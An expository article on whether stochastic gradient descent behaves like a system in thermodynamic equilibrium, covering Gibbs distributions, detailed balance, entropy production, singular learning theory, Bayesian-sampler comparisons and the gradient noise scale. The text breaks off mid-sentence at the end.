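# Equilibrium theories of learning and stochastic gradient descent: where they fail and what still holds

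## What would it mean for SGD to be in equilibrium?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. The vector θ holds the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network performs with those weights, averaged over all N training examples, and training tries to find weights that make it low. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so SGD estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. Each estimate is slightly wrong in a different way, which makes the weights jitter as they move toward lower loss.

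Under SGD, a network's weights move much like a microscopic bead in water, which is subject to a steady force and random kicks from the water molecules. Statistical mechanics can be used to predict where the bead is likely to be once it reaches thermal equilibrium with the water, and theorists have long applied the same theory to learning. *Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) traces the first mapping of this kind to work more than thirty years old. The theory is attractive because it provides a temperature and a formula for the probability of any set of weights, with no need to follow the training run that led there. Whether these apply to SGD depends on what "equilibrium" means, and the word tends to be used for three claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

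### The update and its noise

One step of SGD is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η g_k

where k counts the steps, η is the learning rate and g_k is the gradient averaged over the B examples in the batch. This batch gradient splits into two parts:

g_k = ∇L(θ_k) + ε_k

Here ∇L is the gradient of the full loss and ε_k is the gradient noise, the error from using B examples instead of all N. If each batch is a fresh random draw, every example has the same chance of appearing, and the noise averages to zero. The average SGD step from any given weights is therefore the same as the gradient descent step on the full loss.

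The covariance of the noise gives its size and shape. For batches that sample with replacement, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, show that it equals C(θ)/B, with

C(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i ∇ℓ_iᵀ − ∇L ∇Lᵀ

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. The matrix C is the noise covariance of a single example. It has one row and one column per weight. A diagonal entry measures how much the gradient for one weight varies from example to example, and an off-diagonal entry measures how far the errors in two weights go together. C depends on the data, the architecture and the current weights. It does not depend on η or B.

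A toy case has one weight θ and two examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². The full loss is ½θ² + ½, which has its minimum at θ = 0. The examples' gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1, and the full gradient is θ. With a batch size of one, the noise is −1 or +1 with equal probability at every θ, so C = 1. At the minimum the full gradient is zero, but each example still moves the weight left or right by η. The weight therefore keeps moving around zero, and a theory can at most give the distribution of its position.

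### From steps to a differential equation

The tools of statistical mechanics work in continuous time, so the next move is to replace the steps by a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, give the argument. Let each step last a time η, so that k steps take t = kη. During one step the full gradient moves the weights by −η∇L, which is what the flow dθ/dt = −∇L does in a time η. The noise adds a random displacement with mean zero and covariance η²C/B. Brownian motion, over the same time η, has variance η in every direction. Multiplying its increment by √(η/B) C^{1/2} gives a displacement with the required covariance, and the result is

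dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(η/B) C(θ)^{1/2} dW

Here dθ is the change in the weights over a short time dt. The drift term, −∇L dt, moves the weights steadily downhill. W is a standard Wiener process, or Brownian motion, so its increments dW are independent Gaussian kicks with mean zero and variance dt in each direction. Multiplying dW by C^{1/2}, the matrix whose square is C, makes the kicks larger in some directions than in others, to match the actual gradient noise. The factor √(η/B) sets the overall strength of the noise.

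That factor shrinks as η shrinks. If η went to zero at fixed t, the noise would disappear, leaving gradient flow. The equation describes SGD at a small but non-zero learning rate.

Li and colleagues also show that the equation approximates the distribution of SGD's weights over many runs. It does not reproduce individual runs, because the random draws of examples are unrelated to the Brownian motion. For a broad class of smooth functions of the weights, the average over many SGD runs and the average over many solutions of the equation differ by at most a constant times a power of η. This holds even if the gradient noise is not Gaussian. Agreement between distributions is the right kind for studying equilibrium, which is itself a property of distributions, but the guarantee covers a fixed stretch of time and so does not by itself extend to the long-run state.

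### A particle in a heat bath

The comparison is based on a colloidal particle, a bead small enough for water molecules to push about. *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (Seifert, 2012) uses it as the main example throughout. The bead drifts at a speed equal to the force on it times its mobility, μ, and random kicks make it diffuse at a rate D. In equilibrium, these satisfy the Einstein relation D = μT, where T is the temperature of the water in units of energy. The relation holds because the molecules that kick the bead also slow it down.

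With the mobility set to one and the loss in the role of potential energy, the bead's equation of motion becomes

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2T) dW

This is Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent plus Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere and in all directions. The SGD equation has the same form, with √(η/B) C^{1/2} in place of √(2T). But SGD has no general counterpart to the Einstein relation. Its drift comes from the mean of the per-example gradients and its noise from their spread, and datasets with the same mean gradient can have different spreads.

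To get from the equation of motion to a distribution, imagine a very large number of training runs with the same settings and different random draws. Let p(θ, t) be the density of runs near θ at time t. Runs do not appear or vanish, so the number in any region changes only when some of them cross its boundary. Written as an equation, this is

∂p/∂t = −∇·J

which has the same form as the law for the mass of a flowing liquid. J is the probability current: at each point of weight space, the direction and size of the net flow of runs. The symbol ∇· stands for the divergence, the amount by which outflow from a point exceeds inflow. The derivation in *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the theory of neural networks, obtains J from the mean and the variance of a single short step, which for Gaussian noise is all the information there is. For SGD the current is

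J = −p ∇L − (η/2B) ∇·(C p)

The term with ∇L moves probability toward lower loss. The term with C spreads it out, from regions of higher density to regions of lower density when C is constant. Substituting this current into the conservation law gives the Fokker–Planck equation.

Now suppose that the noise is as simple as that of the bead: C = cI, where I is the identity matrix and c a constant. The current simplifies to

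J = −p ∇L − (ηc/2B) ∇p

It vanishes at every point if ∇p/p = −∇L/T, with

T = ηc/(2B)

and integrating gives p ∝ exp(−L/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, also called the Boltzmann distribution. Comparing the two equations of motion gives the same temperature, since √(2T) has to equal √(ηc/B).

Under the formula, a small difference in loss can make a large difference in density. With c = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 32, T is about 0.0016. If two settings of the weights then differ in loss by 0.005, the one with the lower loss has e^{3.2}, or about 25, times the density of the other. Doubling the batch size raises the ratio to e^{6.4}, or about 600. In the toy case with two examples, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian around zero with variance η/(2B). At η = 0.1 and B = 1, this variance is 0.05, and the exact value for the discrete update, η/(B(2 − η)), is 0.053.

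The Gibbs distribution exists only if the integral of exp(−L/T) over all weights is finite, and for some simple losses it is not. For example, a network might have two weights, u and v, whose product is its output, and a loss ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero along the whole curve uv = 1, which extends to infinity, and the integral diverges at every temperature T, so this loss has no Gibbs distribution. Chaudhari and Soatto exclude such cases by confining the weights to a bounded region. They note that it is also enough for the loss to grow without limit as the weights grow, as it does when training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

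### Stationary, in equilibrium, quasi-static

A distribution p is stationary if it has stopped changing, so that ∂p/∂t = 0. By the conservation law, this requires the divergence of J to be zero, which means that every small region gains as many runs as it loses. Equilibrium also requires J itself to be zero. No net probability then flows anywhere, and every transition occurs as often as its reverse, a condition physicists call detailed balance. Huang and Deng (2026) make the same distinction in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, calling a stationary state an equilibrium if J = 0 and a non-equilibrium stationary state if J ≠ 0.

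On a line, a steady state and an equilibrium are the same thing. *Lecture notes* give the reason. In one dimension a current with zero divergence is the same at every point, and since nothing flows in from infinity, it must be zero. The differential equation for the toy case with one weight can therefore settle only into equilibrium. The argument fails on a ring, because a current can circulate without piling up anywhere. Seifert uses this set-up, with a constant force pushing a bead along a ring. The probability of finding the bead at any given place eventually stops changing, but the bead keeps circling. Such loops are already possible with two weights, and a real network has millions or more.

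A process can have a stationary distribution without being in equilibrium, as an example with three states shows. A particle moves between states 1, 2 and 3 on a ring, jumping to each neighbour at a rate of one jump per unit time. In the long run it spends a third of its time in each state. Jumps between any two states are equally frequent in both directions, so this is equilibrium. If anticlockwise jumps are forbidden, the particle cycles through 1, 2 and 3 in order, and by symmetry it still spends a third of its time in each state. The stationary distribution is unchanged, but probability now flows clockwise across every link at a rate of one third per unit time.

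We can distinguish these two rings by the order of events, but not by any number of snapshots. We can also test for detailed balance using the jump rates. It holds if, for every closed loop, the product of the rates in one direction equals the product in the other. The two products are 1 and 1 for the symmetric ring, and 1 and 0 for the one-way ring. *Probability currents as principal characteristics in the statistical mechanics* presents this test as a property of the dynamics, with no need to know the stationary distribution.

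A loss curve that has levelled off is not evidence that SGD is in equilibrium. It does not even prove that the distribution of the weights is stationary, since the weights can drift along a valley floor where the loss is constant. A complete histogram of the weights, which would be impractical to collect, could show only that their distribution had stopped changing, not that SGD was in equilibrium.

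SGD can also be in equilibrium without following the Gibbs distribution for its loss. Chaudhari and Soatto prove, under some assumptions about the long-run state, that the stationary distribution follows the loss itself only when the noise is isotropic, that is, when C is a constant multiple of the identity. Their further claim that any other noise sets up a circulating current is too strong. Take a bowl-shaped loss ½(h₁θ₁² + h₂θ₂²), with curvatures h₁ and h₂, and let the noise act independently on the two weights with strengths c₁ and c₂. Each weight settles into its own equilibrium, with variances ηc₁/(2Bh₁) and ηc₂/(2Bh₂), and there is no current. But if c₁ and c₂ differ, the weights have different temperatures, and no single T makes the stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L/T). The system is in equilibrium for a function other than the loss. A current appears when the directions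 of the noise and the curvature don't line up.

A process is quasi-static if the settings change so slowly that the system stays in equilibrium for the current settings. If we raise the energy of state 1 in the symmetric ring until its Gibbs factor is half that of each other state, its equilibrium probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5. The effect of the ring's earlier state fades within roughly a third of a time unit, so if the energy rises slowly, over a hundred units, the actual probability closely follows the equilibrium value. If the energy rises all at once, the probability is still 1/3 just afterwards, and the system is out of equilibrium until jumps between states have redistributed the probability.

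The learning rate η is the setting that usually changes during training. With isotropic noise, lowering η lowers T, and a quasi-static schedule would take the weights through a sequence of Gibbs distributions, each slightly colder than the last. This requires an equilibrium at every fixed η and a schedule that is slow compared with the time the weights need to settle. The one-way ring meets only the second condition when its jump rates change very gradually. It stays close to its stationary state throughout, but the process is not quasi-static because the ring never has an equilibrium.

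### Entropy production

A measure of the distance from equilibrium follows from the order of events. Record a path, meaning the full sequence of states over some period. Compare the probability of that path with the probability of the same path in reverse order, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

σ = ln ( P[path] / P[reversed path] )

*Stochastic Calculus Approach to Thermodynamics of Jump Processes* (2025) defines entropy production as the average of σ over all paths. Although σ can be negative for a single path, its average cannot be negative and is zero only if every path is as likely as its reverse.

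*Statistics of Infima and Stopping Times of Entropy Production* (2016) describes an observer who watches a recording of a random process and has to decide whether it is playing forwards or backwards. Entropy production is the rate at which evidence about the direction builds up, measured in log-odds. In equilibrium, a recording of any length contains no evidence about its direction.

When a particle jumps between states on the ring, each jump in the stationary state contributes to the entropy production the logarithm of the ratio of its rate to the reverse jump's rate. Zeraati, Jafarpour and Hinrichsen start from this formula in *Entropy Production of Nonequilibrium Steady States with Irreversible Transitions* (2012). If the clockwise rate is 2 and the anticlockwise rate is 1, a clockwise jump contributes ln 2 and an anticlockwise jump −ln 2. A full clockwise turn of three jumps contributes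 3 ln 2, so it is eight times as likely as its reverse. The particle completes a net third of a turn per unit time, so the entropy production is ln 2, or about 0.69, per unit time. This agrees with the general rule for cycles in *Entropy Production in Mesoscopic Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2016), which multiplies the net number of turns per unit time by the logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward turns.

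On the one-way ring the reverse rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite entropy production. This is correct for the ring as defined, because a single anticlockwise jump on film would prove that the film was running backwards. For physical devices, Zeraati and colleagues regard the infinity as an artefact, because a real reverse rate may be tiny but is never exactly zero. They estimate the reverse rate from the absence of reverse jumps during the observation, and obtain a finite entropy production that grows with the logarithm of the observation time.

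For continuous motion, the entropy production rate is calculated from the probability current J instead of the jump rates. Seifert derives the mean rate for the bead as the integral of J²/(Dp) over all positions, which is zero only if J is zero everywhere. On a ring with a uniform force f and no other forces, the bead drifts at speed v = μf and the rate is fv/T, the power delivered by the force divided by the temperature. Adhikari and colleagues apply the same definition to SGD, replacing D with the diffusion matrix (η/2B)C. The formula then contains the inverse of C, so it requires some noise in every direction in weight space. A current along a direction without noise would make the rate infinite, as one-way jumps do.

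Entropy production is also positive while a system's distribution is changing. Suppose the particle on the symmetric ring starts in state 1 with certainty. The rates satisfy detailed balance throughout, but the distribution has to spread out, and a film of many such particles leaving state 1 has an obvious direction in time. By the time the particle is equally likely to be in any state, the total entropy production is ln 3. Detailed balance is a property of the rates, so a system that satisfies it is still out of equilibrium until its distribution has settled.

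### What the thermal words refer to

For the bead, these quantities are physical. The temperature is that of the water, and Seifert shows that T times the log-ratio for a path, given its starting point, is the heat the bead passes to the water along that path. In SGD, the noise comes instead from the choice of examples, usually made by a random-number generator. T = ηc/(2B) has the units of the loss and doesn't depend on the temperature of the processors, but doubling the batch size halves it. "Entropy" refers to the spread of the distribution over weights, and "heat" to a quantity computed from the probabilities of paths through weight space.

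Seifert remarks that many of the relations in his field hold for any random process without memory, and that reading the terms as heat and work is "not mandatory" for deriving them. Adhikari and colleagues accordingly introduce the entropy production of a training run as an analogy. If two computers carried out the same run with the same random draws, the weights would follow the same path and the entropy production would be identical, even if one computer used more electricity. Landauer's principle sets a physical lower limit on the heat that a computer must release when it erases information, but Huang and Deng treat its link to the entropy production of SGD as an analogy that nobody has yet made quantitative for practical training.

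## Which theories of learning assume equilibrium, and what do they get right?

The statistical mechanics of learning starts from the Gibbs distribution. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) assumes that training is random and leaves the network in a Gibbs distribution at some temperature. A related paper, *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, considers only algorithms that lead to such a distribution. Under that assumption, the theory can predict how well a network will do on new examples.

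### Learning curves from a Gibbs distribution

A simple case is the perceptron, a network with d weights that outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. A second perceptron, the teacher, labels N random examples, and the first has to reproduce the labels. Each mistake on a training example counts as one unit of energy. Very few weight settings agree closely with the teacher, while a great many disagree with it on about half of all inputs, so there is a trade-off between low energy and high entropy.

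In the high-temperature limit, T and the number of examples per weight are both large. The training error of each setting can then stand in for its generalisation error ε, the fraction of new examples it gets wrong. The most probable ε is the one that minimises

f(ε) = (N/(dT)) ε − s(ε)

where s(ε) is the logarithm of the number of settings with error ε, divided by d. More data makes the first term larger and so favours lower errors. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the change is sudden. When N/(dT) passes about 1.7, the most probable error drops from about 30% to zero. This is a phase transition, like the freezing of water.

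The theory becomes less reliable when no setting of the weights can reproduce the teacher's rule. Seung and colleagues found that two shortcuts, the high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation, then generally give the wrong shape for the learning curve. They also found that the loss can have many equally good minima separated by high barriers. A training run might need an extremely long time to cross these barriers, so the assumption that training reaches equilibrium is least safe in this case.

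Haussler, Kearns and colleagues later used these ideas to prove bounds in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. The bounds can be much tighter than those of Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, the standard worst-case theory of generalisation, and they reproduce the sudden drops.

### Constant-rate SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution over the weights by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the data, then normalises the result to get the posterior. If L is the average negative log-probability per example, with the prior's contribution included, and N is the number of examples, the posterior is proportional to exp(−NL). This is the Gibbs distribution at temperature 1/N, so an algorithm that reached this equilibrium would be doing Bayesian inference.

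One way to reach equilibrium is to add isotropic Gaussian noise to the gradient, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), whereas ordinary SGD has only the noise from its batches. Theorists still rely on the equivalence between SGLD and Bayesian inference. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), for instance, derives the noise and prior variances of the Bayesian model that correspond to a given SGLD temperature.

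Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked how close ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate can come to the posterior. They make four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C is constant over the region that the weights visit.
- The steps are small enough for a differential equation to replace them.
- The loss in that region is a bowl, ½θᵀHθ, that curves upwards in every direction.

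The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance Σ satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C

The posterior is also a Gaussian, with covariance (NH)⁻¹. Mandt and colleagues choose the learning rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is the average log-ratio of their densities. The best value is

η* = 2Bd/(N Tr C)

where Tr C, the sum of the diagonal entries of C, is the total gradient variance over all d weights. With a batch size of 32, 50,000 examples and an average variance of 1 per weight, η* is about 0.0013. At this learning rate, the average temperature η Tr C/(2Bd) equals 1/N, as the posterior requires.

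A single learning rate can adjust only the overall width of the distribution. The distribution's shape matches the posterior only if the noise is isotropic. To correct the shape, Mandt and colleagues replace η with the matrix (2B/N)C⁻¹, which shortens the steps in noisy directions. Under their assumptions, SGD then samples the exact posterior. The same matrix sets both the response to the gradient and the strength of the diffusion, which restores the Einstein relation that plain SGD lacks.

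The covariance formula worked well in tests on linear regression, with data on wine quality, and on logistic regression, both of which have a single bowl-shaped minimum. The formula doesn't require equilibrium, because it gives the correct Σ for the quadratic model even when the noise and the curvature do not line up and a probability current circulates. Its success is therefore evidence for a stationary state of the predicted size, but doesn't show whether there is a current.

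For losses of any shape, *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) likewise equates SGD with Langevin dynamics only if the noise is constant and isotropic. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still describes SGD as formally a Gibbs sampler, assuming small batches and a noise covariance that varies slowly with the weights. These assumptions are not enough, because even a constant covariance can be far from isotropic.

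### Singular learning theory

Neural networks also violate the bowl assumption. The loss ½(uv − 1)² is zero along a whole curve, so at each of its minima there is a direction with no curvature. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such cases. It describes the Bayesian posterior, and its central quantity is the free energy, minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−NL) over the weights, weighted by the prior. For large N,

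F ≈ N L₀ + λ log N

where L₀ is the lowest loss in the region under study and λ is the learning coefficient. The region with the lowest F has the highest posterior probability.

The second term measures the volume of weights with near-minimal loss. Only weights with a loss within about 1/N of the minimum contribute much to the integral, because exp(−NL) is small elsewhere. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, defines λ by how fast this volume shrinks. Near a minimum, the volume of weights with excess loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Setting ε = 1/N gives a volume of about N^{−λ}, whose negative logarithm is λ log N.

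In a d-dimensional bowl the volume shrinks like ε^{d/2}, so λ = d/2. This gives the penalty in the classical Bayesian information criterion, ½ log N per parameter. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) explains that λ replaces d/2 for singular models. The loss ½(uv − 1)² has two weights but λ = ½, because the loss changes only in the direction across the curve uv = 1. For a single weight with loss θ⁴, λ = ¼. A small λ means that a large volume of weights fits almost equally well.

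The balance between the two terms depends on the amount of data. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 higher than another but is flatter, with a learning coefficient lower by 5. With 1,000 examples, its loss term is higher by 10 and its coefficient term is lower by 5 log 1,000, or about 35, so the flatter region dominates the posterior. With 10,000 examples, the differences are 100 and about 46, so the region with the lower loss dominates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the expected generalisation error of Bayesian prediction as λ/N, where λ is the learning coefficient and N is the number of examples, so the flatter of two solutions with equal loss should do better on new data.

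These results describe the posterior. *Math for AI safety* says the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, "not directly for stochastic gradient descent". *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, also notes that SGD need not find the most probable weights under the posterior, but reports that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments.

Part of that usefulness does not depend on SGD being a sampler. Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network by running Langevin sampling around its weights. The estimate describes the shape of the loss near those weights, however the network reached them. The claim that training tends towards low λ is about the dynamics and needs a separate argument.

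Larsson gives a partial result for Langevin dynamics. He considers weights that start at zero loss and move under isotropic noise, while the force back towards zero loss becomes very strong. An example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. On the x-axis, noise keeps pushing the weights slightly off the axis in the y-direction, where the loss is steeper the larger x is. Averaged over these fast excursions, the force on x is proportional to −2/x, which drives x towards zero. The weights eventually reach the y-axis and stay there. The learning coefficient λ is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the y-axis, so the weights have moved to where it is smaller.

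Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion on general zero-loss sets, but does not prove that the process converges to it. The candidate has the same strong bias towards low λ. His method requires a smooth (real-analytic) loss and does not immediately extend to general SGD noise. He sees little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer singular solutions, but cites growing experimental evidence that it does.

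### Trained networks against the posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two distributions directly. They trained a fully connected network a million times, from different random starting weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. They defined the function the network had learned by the labels it then gave to 100 test images. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network with random weights that fit the training data.

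There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings of the test images, but a few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

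This strong agreement cannot have come from equilibration, because the runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data, before the weights could have settled into a stationary state. Mingard and colleagues attribute the match to the network's architecture, which gives simple functions so much of weight space that both random sampling and SGD find them. Their test compares functions, not weights, so it cannot detect differences between weight settings that give the same labels.

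Stopping early matters because the outcome can depend on the order of two limits. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that letting the noise vanish first and then training for a long time gives gradient flow, while the reverse order gives the posterior. Gradient flow can remain forever in the first minimum it reaches, whereas Langevin dynamics at any positive temperature eventually visits every minimum.

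In the more recent *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared the weights themselves. They trained many identical small networks on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often each method reached each cluster. The raw SGD frequencies differed from the posterior, but almost matched it after they were reweighted with a formula based on the local learning coefficient, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

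The length scale in the reweighting formula was chosen by checking how well different values fitted the SGD results. The close match therefore shows that adjusting one number can make the two distributions match closely on a small problem, but it is not an advance prediction of the SGD distribution.

Their other measurements are evidence against a settled state, at least for some networks. In three small language models, the distance the weights moved kept growing as a power of training time, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49. In three image networks, the exponent was at most 0.004, so the distance hardly grew. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume an approximate steady state but acknowledge that SGD might instead have a non-equilibrium steady state.

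### Does SGD minimise a free energy?

The Gibbs distribution at temperature T minimises the free energy F = U − TS among all distributions over the weights, where U is the average loss and S is the entropy of the distribution. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested whether SGD also minimises free energy in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, for 1.6 million steps at a range of fixed learning rates. The networks were scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. They kept the weights on a sphere of fixed radius and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 successive weight vectors.

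At each learning rate, they set the temperature T to dU/dS, the slope of loss against entropy, rather than computing it from η/B. The observed state therefore satisfies the condition for minimum free energy by construction. They could then test only whether this temperature was well defined and rose with the learning rate.

It did in an underparameterised network, which is too small to fit every training image. The researchers left out the lowest learning rates, where training had not settled, and the highest, where the entropy had stopped rising. An overparameterised network, large enough to fit every image, behaved the same way at moderate learning rates. At low learning rates, its loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature decayed towards zero.

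The difference comes from the noise near the minimum. If a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero there, so the batch noise disappears and the weights can come to rest. A smaller network cannot fit every example perfectly, so the gradients cancel only on average and the noise persists, as it does for a bead in water, which molecules keep hitting wherever it is. In the larger network, the gradients of single batches shrank more slowly than the full gradient, which suggests that even it was not fully overparameterised. With smaller training sets, the two rates were closer.

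The successful part of the test is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it looks. It compares each stationary state only with those at other learning rates, and it succeeds whenever loss rises with entropy at an increasing rate. The quadratic model of Mandt and colleagues passes even when it has a circulating current. Its average loss above the minimum is U = η Tr C/(4B), and its entropy is (d/2) log η plus a constant. The slope is therefore

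dU/dS = η Tr C/(2Bd)

This is a perfectly good temperature that rises with the learning rate, whether or not the current is zero.

### An ideal gas of weights

A second paper from the same group lets the radius change. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always at right angles to the weight vector, so every gradient step makes the vector longer. The radius r settles where this growth balances the decay, at

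r⁴ = η(d − 1)σ²/(2P)

where P is the weight-decay coefficient and σ² the gradient variance per direction at unit radius.

They then define the pressure as P, the volume as V = r²/2 and the temperature as T = ησ²/(2r²). Substituting these into the balance gives PV = RT with R = (d − 1)/2, which has the same form as the ideal gas law. Stronger weight decay compresses the weights into a smaller sphere, as higher pressure compresses a gas. The law follows from the balance of lengths, and they treat the prediction for the radius mainly as a sanity check.

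A more demanding prediction concerns entropy. In thermodynamics, Maxwell relations connect the way entropy changes with one variable to the way another pair of variables change together. Here the relation becomes

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log P = (d − 1)/2

The researchers tested it on a narrow, 43,692-weight version of ResNet-18, a common image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. After they smoothed the noisy entropy estimates, the two sides agreed to within about 3%. The radius also matched the prediction, except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large and the steps were too coarse for the differential equation.

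In a three-dimensional simulation with isotropic noise, the stationary distribution was a Gibbs distribution for the loss, and all the thermodynamic predictions held. The assumption of isotropic noise failed in the real network, where the noise depended on direction and position, so an unknown function had to replace the loss as the energy. Without that function, the researchers could not check whether SGD minimised the corresponding free energy. The average noise level σ², which is constant in the theory, also changed with the learning rate and weight decay, so they used its measured value. The entropy relation can still hold because it relies on the scale symmetry of the loss and does not need a Gibbs distribution.

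### A close match without detailed balance

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (2023), Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues studied a problem in which they could calculate the transition probabilities. The task is to give each node of a network one of five colours so that no linked nodes match, and each linked pair that matches adds one unit of energy. The Metropolis algorithm, a standard method for sampling a Gibbs distribution, proposes random colour changes. It accepts any change that does not raise the energy, and accepts an increase ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T). The SGD-like algorithm has no temperature. It checks a random fraction b of the links and accepts a change if the energy on those links does not rise.

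For each b, the researchers found the temperature at which Metropolis levelled off at the same energy. At that temperature, the rest of the behaviour matched too. At b = 0.92 and T = 0.49, both algorithms took about the same time to jump from a plateau to a good colouring, on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 nodes. The match held even where both algorithms got stuck and never reached equilibrium.

Detailed balance nevertheless fails. Under Metropolis, the ratio of a move's probability to its reverse's depends only on the change in energy. Take b = 0.9 and a move that creates one conflict and removes none. The SGD-like algorithm accepts this move only if it overlooks the conflicting link, which happens with probability 0.1, and always accepts the reverse. The ratio is 0.1, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.43. A move that creates two conflicts and removes one raises the energy by the same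 amount, but it is accepted with probability 0.172 and its reverse with probability 0.991, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.57. Angelini and colleagues found that an average over all such moves comes close to the fitted temperature, so detailed balance seems to hold roughly on average. They have not yet tested whether the equivalence extends to continuous weights, which ordinary SGD uses.

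A good fit to an equilibrium formula is therefore a reason to trust that formula for the quantities and settings tested so far. It is weak evidence of equilibrium itself, since average loss, entropy, radius and the frequencies of different solutions are all properties of snapshots, and currents can leave snapshots unchanged. Correlating a quantity with its own later values doesn't help either, because in a stationary state this correlation is the same forwards and backwards in time for any process. A test of equilibrium has to compare events with their reverses, for example by checking whether one weight tends to follow another more than the other follows it. Among the studies described here, only Angelini and colleagues make such a comparison, and they find that the forward and reverse moves do not balance.

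## Can one noise scale serve as a temperature?

In these theories, the learning rate η and batch size B affect the temperature only through their ratio, η/B. Many researchers therefore treat η/B as the temperature of a training run, and often call it the noise scale. The same name is also used for the gradient noise scale, Tr C/|∇L|², which estimates the batch size beyond which larger batches stop helping. The person setting up a run chooses η/B, but the gradient noise scale depends on the data and the current weights, and it usually grows as the loss falls.

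### Two derivations

The ratio η/B comes from the formula for isotropic noise, T = ηc/(2B), in which c depends on the data and the network. If the weights have different temperatures in a simple bowl-shaped loss, doubling η/B doubles each temperature.

Smith and Le, in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use ηN/B instead of η/B. The factor N appears because they take the energy to be the total loss over all N examples rather than the average. Since exp(−L/T) = exp(−NL/(NT)), the temperature for the total loss is NT = ηNc/(2B), and in these units the Bayesian posterior has temperature 1. For a given dataset, the two ratios differ only by the constant factor N. But if the dataset doubles in size, keeping ηN/B fixed means halving η/B.

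The gradient noise scale comes from a calculation about a single step, which Sam McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018 and Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, restate. Expanding the loss to second order around the current weights and averaging over batches gives

E[L(θ − ηg)] ≈ L − η|∇L|² + ½η² (∇LᵀH∇L + Tr(HC)/B)

where E stands for the average and H is the Hessian. The term in η is the gain from moving downhill. The terms in η² are the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. At the best learning rate for this step, the average loss falls by

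ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = Tr(HC)/(∇LᵀH∇L)

where ΔL_max is the best reduction possible with the exact gradient. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the two regimes. Far below B_noise, the best learning rate grows roughly in proportion to B. Far above it, the best learning rate levels off and a larger batch gains little. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and B_noise becomes Tr C/|∇L|². This simplified version is much cheaper to measure, and it is the one researchers usually report.

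Suppose Tr C = 1000 and |∇L|² = 1. The gradient estimate from a batch of 100 has a total variance of 10, ten times the squared length of the true gradient. At a batch size of 1,000, the two are equal. If the curvature is the same in every direction, a step makes 9% of the maximum progress at a batch size of 100, 50% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 therefore cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as many examples, while increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the steps by a factor of 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as many examples.

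If B_noise stayed constant during training, the number of steps K and of examples D needed to reach a given loss would be

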